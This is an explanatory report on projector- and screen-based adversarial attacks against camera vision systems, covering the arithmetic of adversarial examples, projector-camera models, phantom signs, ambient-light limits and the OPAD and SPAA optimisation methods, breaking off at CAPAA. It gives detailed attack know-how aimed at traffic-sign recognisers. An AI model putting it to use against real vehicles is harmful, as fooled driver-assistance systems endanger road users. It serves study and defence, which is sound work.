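# Projected and displayed images that fool machine vision, and how to detect them

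## What a projected or displayed attack is

A projected or displayed attack uses light from a projector aimed at a surface, or from a screen such as a digital billboard, to make a camera-based vision system misread a scene. The attacker does not touch the camera, the software or the image file. The camera records the altered scene accurately, but the model interprets it wrongly. Much of the research concerns traffic signs and driver-assistance systems, because a car that misses a stop sign, or brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, can hurt people.

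### Classifiers, detectors and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns one label, such as "stop sign", to an image. It computes a probability for each possible label and picks the label with the highest. An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box round each and labels every box. Traffic-sign recognisers are usually classifiers. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), a study of projector attacks on stop signs, explains that they take a cutout of the sign and not the full scene. An attacker can make either kind of model give a wrong label, and can also make a detector miss an object or draw a box where there is nothing.

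An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how so small a change can flip a label, using a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. The logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve, then converts the score into a probability. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The most damaging choice is to brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one. All the changes then push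 the score the same way, and it rises by

ε × m × n,

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight.

For example, a classifier might score a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, using weights that average 0.05 in size. If the image's score for "stop sign" is −2, the probability of that label is 12%. Changing every pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. This brings the score to +3 and the probability to 95%. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

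Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They had to change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is plainly visible, though people could still read the digits. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Researchers have not agreed that this is the full explanation, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023).

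The attacker in this example has to know the model's weights to pick the right direction for each pixel. That makes it a white-box attack, one made with access to the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker has no such access and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Black-box attackers often compute the alteration on their own model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool others. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters.

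An attack can also be targeted, aiming at one chosen wrong label, or untargeted, aiming at any wrong label. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026), one of the newest projector attacks, formally defines both by the model's top label and requires the visible change to stay below a set threshold. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of images or video frames in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

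### From the image file to the physical world

Early adversarial examples were files that the attacker fed straight to the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested what happens when the image reaches the model through a camera. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the printouts with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, cropped the pictures and gave them to Inception v3, an image classifier. Their "fast" method took a single step of the kind described above. Their most refined method took many small steps towards the label that the model had rated least likely.

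On the digital files, the refined method was much stronger. With changes of up to 16 on the 255-step brightness scale, the classifier labelled only 1% of the refined images correctly, against 36% of the fast ones. After the images were printed and photographed, the fast method was stronger, as accuracy rose to 60% on the refined images but stayed at 36% on the fast ones. (Unaltered images that went through the same process scored between 71% and 80%.) The share of adversarial images that stopped fooling the classifier after this process, which Kurakin and colleagues called the "destruction rate", was 72% for the refined method and 12.5% for the fast one, on about a hundred images each. Their explanation is that refined perturbations depend on subtle relationships between exact pixel values, which a printer and a camera do not preserve.

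They also applied distortions to the image files one at a time. Changing the brightness or contrast barely weakened the adversarial effect, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the examples made by the multi-step methods. In a small black-box demonstration, the printed pictures also fooled a phone app that ran a different model.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) uses the same set-up and reports a more severe result. Printing destroyed the perturbations computed on the file alone. Perturbations computed with the printer and camera in the loop survived and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero, but they worked poorly as files. Success against a file is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work against a camera, and vice versa.

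Photographing a flat sheet with a phone is also an easier test than fooling a moving car's camera with a road sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties of using an altered sign. The camera's distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches. Light and weather vary, and the lens or the sign may be dirty. The attacker controls the surface of the sign but not the background. The change must be large enough for the sensor to register, and a printer must be able to reproduce its colours.

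The standard way to deal with this variation is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker looks for one alteration that fools the model on average over many simulated conditions. In symbols, the attacker chooses the altered input x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

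Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen range, such as a rotation or dimmer light. P is the probability the model gives the target label y, and d measures the visible difference between x′ and x. λ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference, and E is the average over all the transformations. In practice, a computer draws a random batch of transformations, works out which small change to x′ would improve the average over that batch, makes the change, and repeats the process with a new batch.

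Athalye and colleagues computed a colour pattern for a 3D-printed turtle in this way. The simulated conditions included every rotation, brightness from half to double, colour errors and camera noise. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso got that label 59 times.

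Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible perturbation, and the attack is not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range. Simulations also omit some real-world effects, so Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs of signs, taken at different distances and angles, to their synthetic variations. With projected light, simulated and real results can differ considerably. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) cites an earlier attack, designed in computer graphics, that performed worse in a real room because reflectance, ambient light and camera noise are hard to simulate. Many projector studies now use a projector-camera model, a formula or trained network that predicts what the camera records when a given pattern falls on a given scene.

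### Projected perturbations, phantoms and anamorphic images

Attacks with projectors and screens come in three forms, which differ in what is physically present and in what gives them away.

A projected perturbation is a light pattern cast on a real object so that a model misclassifies or fails to detect it. Lovisotto and colleagues projected such patterns onto a stop sign, and object detectors no longer detected it. The pattern does not have to look like anything recognizable. Screens can also display patterns that fool a model. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes screens mounted on a car that switch between patterns depending on the camera's position, to keep a detector from detecting the car.

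A phantom is a picture of an absent object, which the attacker projects or displays. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues got a Tesla on Autopilot to stop for a stop sign that flashed on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector cast false lane lines on a track. According to that paper, such features "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". A model that labels a good picture of a stop sign "stop sign" is doing what its makers trained it to do, so the attacker needs no access to its parameters, and making the model better at recognising stop signs does not solve the problem.

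An anamorphic image is a picture stretched on a surface so that it looks correctly proportioned from only one viewpoint, like the pavement drawings that seem to stand up from the ground. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed pictures of vehicles for a road surface, and several detectors detected them as real vehicles from a few metres away. They tested the pictures as flat decals in CARLA, a driving simulator, so the results provide little direct evidence about projected versions. Despite the paper's title, this report classes these pictures as anamorphic images rather than phantoms. An anamorphic image usually shows an absent object, as a phantom does, but it deserves separate treatment because it looks distorted from all but one viewing position.

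Stickers can cause the same errors. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a classifier give the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Stickers let an attacker put black or white anywhere on the sign, whereas most light projected onto a stop sign reflects back reddish.

An attacker can also project light into the camera's lens instead of onto the scene. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) pointed a projector at the camera so that reflections between the lens elements formed a picture on the sensor. They could make a nonexistent sign appear in the image or alter the appearance of a real one, but the scene did not change, so anyone inspecting the real sign would have found nothing on it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) achieves a comparable result with a dotted sticker on the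 lens.

Some borderline cases are closely related to projected perturbations because they put light on a real object, but they don't involve a projector. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80. They also describe LEDs whose flicker people don't notice but which leaves stripes in the camera's image, because the sensor reads out its rows one after another.

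### What light offers an attacker

*CAPAA* (2025) defines projector-based attacks as those that change an object's illumination without physical contact. The attacker needs a line of sight to the object but doesn't have to walk up to it. An attacker who can insert a few frames into a billboard advertisement may not even need to be nearby.

Control of timing is probably the larger advantage. A sticker affects every car that passes, and passengers may wonder why cars keep missing the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a projection can target one vehicle and then be switched off, leaving no trace on the object. The attacked camera's footage would still contain the pattern, if anyone keeps it. The projection also has to show up against the other light on the surface, which is a serious handicap in daylight.

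### The first projector experiment

In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) moved from printed attacks to projected light. They worked in an ordinary office with a projector, a webcam and a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". Their first target was a printed picture of a horse on the wall. The projector cast a dark square of 32 by 32 pixels containing a single coloured pixel, so the attack had only five adjustable numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. A search procedure called differential evolution projected each of a group of candidate settings, photographed the result, recorded the classifier's confidence and generated new candidates from the best. The probability of "horse" fell from 98% to 22%.

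The second target was a solid object, a toy car. The classifier's probability for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and its answer became "truck", at 57%.

These figures do not show that the pattern mattered, since plain light might have had the same effect. Nichols and Jasper checked this in a second round, with toy figures for all ten classes, a filter to dim the projector and a white background in place of the dark one. They compared ordinary room light with plain white projector light, with a randomly placed pixel and with the search. Automobile, bird, horse and ship stayed at practically 100% throughout. The other six classes lost confidence:

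| Mean probability of the true class | Room light | White light | Random pixel | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100.0% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Cat | 99.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Deer | 99.9% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Dog | 99.3% | 51.2% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Truck | 100.0% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

The search gave the lowest mean only for deer and dog. Its averages somewhat understate its effect, because they cover all 200 captures from the search, including weak candidates, while the other conditions had 20 captures each. Its best single capture of the dog went down to 12%, while white light never got below 39%. Still, most of the drop came from simply adding light. The experiment showed that a projector can disrupt a weak classifier, but not how much a carefully computed pattern adds.

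The camera, projector and object also stayed in fixed positions, so Nichols and Jasper declined to call the toy-car result a three-dimensional attack. Eight years later, Han and colleagues tested their projections from 20 randomly chosen viewpoints.

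## How projected light changes what the camera records

Nichols and Jasper found their patterns by trial and error because they could not predict what their webcam would record. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) introduced OPAD, a method that replaces trial and error with a projector-camera model, which calculates the camera's image from the projector's input. The model also shows which images a projector cannot produce on a given object, which largely explains why projected light fools a classifier on some surfaces and not on others.

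### From projector input to camera value

A projector receives three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Call these numbers f, and let each run from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The camera records three numbers, g, for the spot on the object where that pixel lands. OPAD's model connects the two:

g = V·M(f) + b.

M is the projector's response, or how much light it emits for a given input. The light is not proportional to the input. Many projectors roughly follow a power law, and with an exponent of 2.2, half the maximum input produces 0.5^2.2 ≈ 22% of the maximum light. M acts on each colour separately and does not depend on what the projector is pointing at.

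V describes how light changes between the projector and the camera's sensor. It is a 3×3 matrix, a table of nine numbers, because each of the three projector colours can affect each of the three camera channels. For example, projected green light mostly raises the camera's green value but also raises red and blue a little, because the colour bands of projectors and cameras overlap.

This colour-mixing matrix comes from research on projecting pictures onto ordinary walls, doors and curtains. Nayar, Peri and colleagues, in *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections*, derived the entry that links projector colour K to camera channel L as

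∫ w_K(λ) s(λ) q_L(λ) dλ.

Here w_K is the spectrum of the projector colour, s is the share of light at wavelength λ that the surface reflects, and q_L is the sensitivity of the camera channel. A wavelength contributes only if the projector emits it, the surface reflects it and the camera detects it. Paint varies from place to place, so OPAD uses a separate matrix for every pixel.

The last term, b, is the ambient light that the surface reflects into the camera. It is what the camera would record with the projector off.

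Each point on a surface reflects a fixed fraction of the light that falls on it, so a brighter projector does not hide the surface's markings. A white letter on a darker sign stays brighter than its surroundings by the same factor. Cancelling a marking requires projected light that varies from point to point. Nayar and colleagues, who wanted a better display, did this on a screen with dark grey squares. Their correction reduced the error in the recorded image from more than 60 of 255 grey levels in some tests to fewer than 3. In *Making One Object Look like Another* (2004), Grossberg, Peri and colleagues used a projector and a camera to change the appearance of real objects. OPAD builds directly on their work and uses the same kind of control to change a classifier's answer. It fits its model to a scene from six photographs.

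### A red-painted pixel

This example applies the formula to a spot of red paint, using invented numbers. Camera values run from 0 to 1, and the three middle columns are the matrix V.

| | Projector red | Projector green | Projector blue | Ambient term b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera red | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Camera green | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Camera blue | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

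Suppose the projector's input is a medium grey, 0.5 in each colour. With the power law above, M turns each 0.5 into 0.22. The camera's red value is then 0.22 × (0.60 + 0.01 + 0.00) + 0.25 = 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.09 for green and 0.05 for blue, so the camera records a dull red.

The next table shows how the strongest colours the projector can send affect this pixel and a white-painted one under the same lights. On white paint, b is 0.25 throughout, and each projector colour adds 0.60 to its own camera channel and 0.05 to any channel next to it in the spectrum.

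| Projector input | Red paint (red, green, blue) | White paint (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.25, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Full red | 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Full green | 0.26, 0.17, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.85, 0.30 |
| Full blue | 0.25, 0.06, 0.09 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 |
| Full white | 0.86, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 |

White paint can take on any of these colours, but the red paint stays red whatever the input. Its red value never falls below 0.25, while its green value never exceeds 0.23 and its blue value never exceeds 0.10.

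Akiyama (2019) describes the same limit in *Increasing Controllability of Color in Projection-Based Appearance Control*. A red surface reflects mainly red light, so it reflects little of any blue or green projected onto it. The limit depends on how bright the projector is compared with the ambient light. In the example, a projector ten times as strong could raise the blue value to 0.63 and make the paint look blue. Akiyama also points out that ambient light makes projected colours pale. When blue is projected onto the white paint, the red value is 0.25, but it would be zero in a dark room.

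Lovisotto and colleagues measured which colours a projector can produce on a real stop sign. They lit the sign with 27 different colours, filmed it and trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the sign's own colour and the projected one. Its predictions were off by less than 1% per channel. They use "projectable colors" to mean the colours that a given spot can take on. The white parts of the sign could take on bluish tones, while the red parts could only become different shades of red. Their attack still worked in dim light, so an attacker needs only enough of the colours that affect the model's output.

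### Where the formula is only approximate

OPAD's formula treats each pixel on its own. *End-to-end Full Projector Compensation* (2020) explains that this can fail because light bounces between neighbouring surfaces, so one projector pixel can light several patches of an object and one camera pixel can receive light from several patches. Blur has a similar effect. In many of its tests, OPAD changed pixels in blocks, often 8 by 8, because the optics could smear finer detail.

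Some single-chip DLP projectors, which form the picture with tiny mirrors, also fit the formula poorly because they add white light or extra colours in ways it does not describe. Grundhöfer's *Practical Non-linear Photometric Projector Compensation* therefore drops the matrix and interpolates between measured colours. Nayar and colleagues also used a DLP projector, but found the matrix a reasonable approximation.

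The much newer attack *VIPA* still uses the same basic elements. It raises the projector's input to a power, multiplies the light by the surface's reflectance and adds an ambient term. It also models the projector's blur, the dependence of reflection on viewing angle and the camera's brightness curve. It limits values to between 0 and 1, since a sensor cannot record anything brighter than its maximum.

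### Why the attack starts from a glow

A projector can only add light, so V·M(f) in the formula is never negative and no camera value can fall below b. This is a serious restriction because the attack on the linear classifier described earlier brightens some pixels and darkens others.

OPAD first lights the whole object evenly, so that the attacker can darken a spot by projecting less light there. For a metal stop sign, Gnanasambandam and colleagues set this even light to an input of 140 on the 255-step scale. In the invented example, an even light of 0.5 puts the red paint's red value at 0.38, which the attacker can then lower to 0.25 or raise to 0.86.

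Gnanasambandam and colleagues report that most classifiers still give the right label under uniform light from the projector. In their demonstration, the classifier was right with the projector off, under uniform light, and under an attack pattern that ignored the properties of the projector and the surface. It was wrong only when the pattern compensated for those properties. In Nichols and Jasper's experiment, however, plain white light caused most of the loss of confidence.

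### Ambient light and contrast

Illuminance, the amount of light that reaches a surface, is measured in lux, and one lux is one lumen per square metre. Lovisotto and colleagues got about 800 lux of white light onto a stop sign from an office projector two metres away. How much this changes the sign's appearance depends on the light already there. The contrast between a spot that receives the full projected light and one that receives none is

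(ambient + projected) / ambient.

A matte surface reflects the same share of both kinds of white light, so its reflectance cancels out of this ratio. With 800 lux of projected light, the contrast in conditions Lovisotto and colleagues describe is as follows.

| Conditions | Ambient light (lux) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast day at sunrise or sunset | 40 | 21 to 1 |
| Lecture hall, slightly dimmed | 120 | 7.7 to 1 |
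| Lecture hall, normal lighting | 180 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Clear day at sunrise or sunset | 400 | 3.0 to 1 |
| Office | 500 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Lecture hall with a floodlight on the sign | 600 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Sunny day | 18,000 | 1.04 to 1 |

On the sunny day, the projector at full power brightens the sign by about 4%. To match the contrast it produced in the dimmed lecture hall, it would have to deliver 120,000 lux, 150 times what it delivers now. Doubling its distance from the sign spreads the beam over four times the area, which cuts the illuminance to a quarter.

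Starting from a glow splits this small range between darkening and brightening. Under the power law above, an input of 140 out of 255 produces about 27% of the full light, or about 214 lux here. From that glow, an attacker can darken a spot by up to 64% or brighten it by up to 175% when the ambient light is 120 lux. On the sunny day, those figures fall to 1.2% and 3.2%.

Cameras usually shorten their exposure in brighter light, which further reduces how much the projector adds to the recorded values. The camera that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure colours automatically shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. Other settings being equal, the same projected light adds only about a quarter as much to the recorded value at the shorter exposure. The picture is still normally exposed because the ambient light is five times as strong.

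Their results on two traffic-sign recognisers show that the attack weakens as ambient light increases, but by different amounts. One recogniser missed the stop sign in nearly all video frames at 120 lux and in 13% at 600 lux. The other missed it in all frames at 120 lux and in 69% at 600 lux. Contrast limits how much the attacker can change the image, but the amount of change needed to fool a recogniser varies between models.

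Designers of projected displays have the same problem with ambient light. Projection mapping, which uses projectors to change the look of real objects, typically needs a dark room, according to *Projection Mapping under Environmental Lighting by Replacing Room Lights with Heterogeneous Projectors* (2024). That system replaces the room lights with projectors that light everything except the target. *High-Contrast Projection Mapping under Light Field Illumination* (2026) describes a similar system that uses an LED display and lenses, and reports at least 1.6 times the contrast of an ordinarily lit room. Both systems require control of the room's lighting, which an attacker outdoors in daytime doesn't have.

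### The images a projector can reach

OPAD's name for the full range of changes that a projector can make to the camera's image is the feasible set, Ω. If f₀ is the input for the glow and δ is the attacker's change to that input, then

Ω = { V·M(f₀ + δ) − V·M(f₀), for every δ with 0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1 }.

The condition on the right limits the projector's output to between off and full. For a single pixel, the possible inputs fill a cube whose three directions are red, green and blue. M turns the cube into a rectangular box, and V slants and squashes the box to give the set. In the invented example, the box stays large for the white paint. For the red paint, it is long in the red direction and thin in the other two, with about one fiftieth of the white paint's volume.

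An attack can work only if some change in Ω is within the attacker's limit on visibility and large enough to move the image across the boundary between the right label and the target label. If no such change exists, a better algorithm does not help. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore describe the problem as one of optics, not of the attack method.

The ambient term b is the same before and after the change, so it cancels out and does not appear in Ω. Bright surroundings still shrink Ω, because they make the camera shorten its exposure, which scales down every entry of V, and because they push pixels towards the sensor's maximum, where extra light no longer registers.

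OPAD limits its calculation to camera images that the projector can produce. After each step of an ordinary digital attack, it converts the desired camera image into the projector input that would produce it. It then sets inputs below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, and recalculates the camera image. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues skipped this correction for a cardigan, the calculated image included colours that the projector could not create on the fabric.

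The conversion is not exact, because the non-linear responses of projectors and cameras generally rule out an exact inverse (*Setup-Independent Full Projector Compensation*, 2026). OPAD's conversion is especially error-prone at both ends of the projector's range. Near the top, a small change in input causes a large change in light, and near the bottom, a small error in the measured light causes a large error in the calculated input. OPAD therefore uses only the middle of the range, so the usable set is smaller than the formula suggests.

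Surfaces can resist for several reasons:

- A strongly coloured surface absorbs most of the light outside its own colour, as the red paint does. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give a bright red shirt as an example, and add that its red value is already very high, so there is little room to raise it.
- A dark surface absorbs light of every colour. *VIPA* lists a dark basketball among its failures, because so little light came back that the method could not model the ball accurately.
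- A shiny surface, such as an apple, reflects much of the light in one direction, like a mirror. A camera outside that direction receives little of it, and a camera within it may record only glare.

Matte fabrics and rough surfaces are easier to attack because they scatter the projected light in all directions and their colours respond to it. Lovisotto and colleagues found traffic signs easier than other objects because of their "high material reflectivity". A highly reflective sign can help the attacker by returning a lot of light to the camera, whereas shiny surfaces hinder the attack when they cause glare or send the light elsewhere.

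### OPAD's results by object

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested how much the surface matters by attacking a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy bear. They made 16 targeted, white-box attempts on each object, one for each combination of four target labels, two classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and two ways of limiting the size of the change. Of the 64 attempts, 31 (48%) succeeded. Each cell in the table below shows successes out of four.

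| Object | Poncho | Wool | Buckler (a small shield) | Whiskey jug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Basketball | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 16 |

The choice of classifier made little difference, with 17 successes in 32 attempts against VGG-16 and 14 in 32 against ResNet-50. The choice of limit made even less difference, with 16 successes under one limit and 15 under the other. The object mattered far more, which fits the idea that the feasible set depends on the surface.

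Optics may not fully explain these results. Most of the successful attacks on the mug got it classified as a jug, and all of those on the teddy bear got it classified as wool. In both cases the target resembles the object in shape or texture, so a smaller change may have been enough to fool the classifier. The teddy bear's low success rate is also odd if fabric is supposed to be easy to attack. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute it to a poor response to projected colours, but they do not compare the measured size of the feasible set with the success rate for each object. With only four objects, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the surface from that of the target label.

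A second experiment tested whether modelling the surface pixel by pixel makes attacks succeed more often. It compared OPAD, which does this, with a method that Nguyen and colleagues had developed for attacks on face recognition, which applies the same colour correction to the whole image. Both methods tried to make VGG-16 classify a book as each of 15 randomly chosen things, such as an alligator or a microphone. OPAD succeeded 10 times and the simpler method 3 times, always on targets where OPAD also succeeded. If the two were equally good, the chance that all seven targets on which they differed would favour the same method is 1 in 64. The experiment used a single book, so the size of the advantage could be quite different on a plain surface, where one correction might work for the whole object.

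The projected patterns also worked despite some changes to the camera's position and settings. One pattern on the metal stop sign still worked after the camera moved by 30 degrees, but it failed when the camera zoomed out too far. Another, calculated for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800, worked at settings from 200 to 1600 but failed at 3200, where many pixels reached their maximum value.

### Whether such an attack can go unnoticed

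Gnanasambandam and colleagues argue that their projector attack, OPAD, cannot be made unnoticeable. In a digital attack, the smallest change that works depends only on how far the image is from the classifier's decision boundary, because the attacker can alter every pixel in the most effective direction. A projector attack is also limited to changes that the projector and surface can produce. If they can't produce a change in the most effective direction, the attacker has to use a less effective one and make a larger change.

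In the earlier linear classifier example, changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each raised the score by 5. Suppose the surface prevents 8,000 of those pixels from changing in the direction that raises the score. The other 2,000 then have to change by 0.05 each, five times as much, to have the same effect. Blur requires still larger changes because it prevents the attacker from using fine detail.

OPAD's own tests are consistent with this reasoning. A fairly weak pattern was enough to turn the book into a "comic book", while a "pretzel" needed a stronger one. Both patterns were visible, but the average difference the camera recorded was small. It ranged from 2.1 to 5.8 levels on the 255-step scale in the successful attacks for which Gnanasambandam and colleagues give figures in the main experiments. This average is a poor measure of what people notice, since a few coarse coloured blocks can stand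 out more than fine noise spread over the whole object.

The argument shows that optics can force the attacker to use a larger change than a digital attack would need, but not that people will always be able to see that change. Its visibility depends on the object, the target label and the classifier, and the geometric analysis covers only linear classifiers. On a responsive surface, with a target label close to the true one, the smallest pattern that works might be very faint, and papers on later methods report fainter patterns.

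The argument also understates how visible the attack is, because OPAD measures the change from the object under the even glow, not from the object with the projector off. *VIPA* does the same with a plain grey projection. A pattern can therefore score as faint even when the glow beneath it is obvious. In 120 lux of ambient light, the 214-lux glow calculated above would make a white surface 2.8 times as bright before the attacker added any pattern. Someone watching when the projector came on would probably notice the change, but a passer-by who arrived later might take the glow for ordinary lighting.

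## How the pattern is computed, and how well it works

Researchers usually find a pattern that fools a classifier by connecting a model of the projector and camera to the classifier and improving the pattern over a few dozen rounds of simulation. In laboratory tests, these patterns often make the classifier give a wrong answer, but they are much less reliable at producing one particular wrong answer. Outdoor results depend heavily on ambient light.

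### The optimisation loop

The attacker first photographs the object under a set of known patterns and fits the projector-camera model to the photographs. The computer then starts from an even grey projection and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the image that the camera would record under the current pattern.
2. Run the target classifier on that image to get a probability for each label.
3. Calculate how a small change in each projected pixel would affect the probability of the chosen wrong label or, in an untargeted attack, of the true label.
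4. Change the pattern slightly, either to fool the classifier more strongly or to make the pattern fainter.
5. Set any projector input below 0 to 0 and any input above 1 to 1.

The effect of each projected pixel follows from the chain rule of calculus:

∂s/∂x_j = Σ_i (∂s/∂I_i) × (∂I_i/∂x_j).

Here s is the label's probability, x_j is the light from projector pixel j, and I_i is the value of camera pixel i. The first factor is the classifier's sensitivity to camera pixel i, and the second is that pixel's sensitivity to projector pixel j.

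In the invented example of the red-painted spot, one unit of projected red light adds 0.60 to the camera's red value and 0.05 to its green value. One unit of projected green adds only 0.01 to red and 0.12 to green. If the classifier is equally sensitive to the camera's red and green values, projected red is five times as effective (0.65 against 0.13). The loop therefore favours colours that the surface reflects. It also avoids the error-prone step in OPAD of working backwards from a desired camera image to a projector input.

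One could in principle measure the same sensitivities by changing one projector value at a time and taking a photograph after each change. Huang and Ling (2020) point out in *SPAA* that a single step would need 196,608 photographs for a projector image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours. They captured 500 training images in three minutes, and at that speed the photographs would take almost 20 hours. With a simulator, they computed all the patterns for a scene in 34 seconds.

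### Balancing strength against visibility

The attacker wants a pattern that is faint and fools the classifier. Each aim has its own loss, a number that the computer minimizes. For a targeted attack, the adversarial loss is the negative of the target label's probability. The stealthiness loss is the distance between the simulated image under the pattern and the image under plain grey light.

Huang and Ling got better results by alternating between the two losses than by minimising their sum, with a weight setting their relative importance. One likely reason is that a fixed weight has to suit every stage of the search, whereas alternating lets the computer work on whichever aim the current pattern fails to meet.

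At each step, the computer strengthens the attack if the target label's probability is below 90% or the visible change is smaller than a size threshold. Otherwise, it makes the pattern fainter. The steps have fixed lengths, and a strengthening step is twice as long as a fading step. The following invented run uses a size threshold of 5.

| Round | Probability of target label | Size of change | Next step |
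|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | Strengthen |
| 8 | 95% | 4.2 | Strengthen, because the change is below 5 |
| 10 | 98% | 5.6 | Fade |
| 12 | 86% | 5.1 | Strengthen, because the probability is below 90% |
| 13 | 92% | 5.4 | Fade |

After the last round, the computer returns the faintest pattern that fooled the classifier in simulation.

The size threshold is a minimum, although the problem's mathematical statement sets a maximum. Both thresholds make the attack stronger than it needs to be in simulation, because a pattern that barely works there will often fail with a real projector and camera.

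### A learned simulator: SPAA

OPAD fits a formula to six photographs, while SPAA trains a neural network on 500 pairs of projected patterns and photographs. One part of the network learns where each projector pixel lands in the camera's image, and the other predicts the resulting colours. The network also receives a mask of the areas that the projector's light cannot reach directly, such as the object's shadow.

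Huang and Ling tested SPAA on 13 scenes with various objects, about 1.5 metres from the projector and camera. For each scene, they made ten targeted attempts and one untargeted attempt on each of three classifiers. The table gives the success rates of the targeted attacks. The last column is the average size of the change that the real camera recorded, given as L2 distance, a standard measure of how much two images differ.

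| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, threshold 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 6.4 |
| SPAA, threshold 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 7.8 |
| SPAA, threshold 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 9.7 |
| SPAA, threshold 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 11.5 |
| Two-step method | 20.0% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 7.6 |

The two-step method first computes an ordinary digital attack on the photograph, then searches for the projector input that would reproduce it. With changes of similar size, it succeeded less than half as often as SPAA. In one scene, the digital attack placed part of its pattern in the shadow of a bucket, where the projector could not reproduce it. These results are strong evidence for accounting for the projector and the surface while computing the pattern.

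Untargeted attacks were much easier. SPAA succeeded in all 13 scenes against every classifier, except at the lowest threshold, where it failed twice against Inception v3. The two-step method did as well as SPAA at that threshold, so the simulator matters most when the attacker wants a particular label. Huang and Ling also tried Nichols and Jasper's single-pixel search on these larger images, but it never produced the target label, even with the pixel enlarged to a 41-by-41 block.

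SPAA's simulator is far from exact. On 200 colourful test patterns, the average distance between the predicted and real photographs was 10.5, about as large as the attack patterns. The error may well be smaller for faint patterns, but it helps explain why a pattern needs a safety margin. The simulator also learns only one scene, from one camera position and under one level of ambient light. Huang and Ling list sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation, and they did not move the camera in their tests.

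### Several classifiers at once: CAPAA

An attacker may not know which classifier a system uses, and some systems combine several. *CAPAA* keeps SPAA's simulator and alternating steps but computes a single pattern against several classifiers. For untargeted attacks, its adversarial loss is a weighted sum of the classifiers' scores for the true label.

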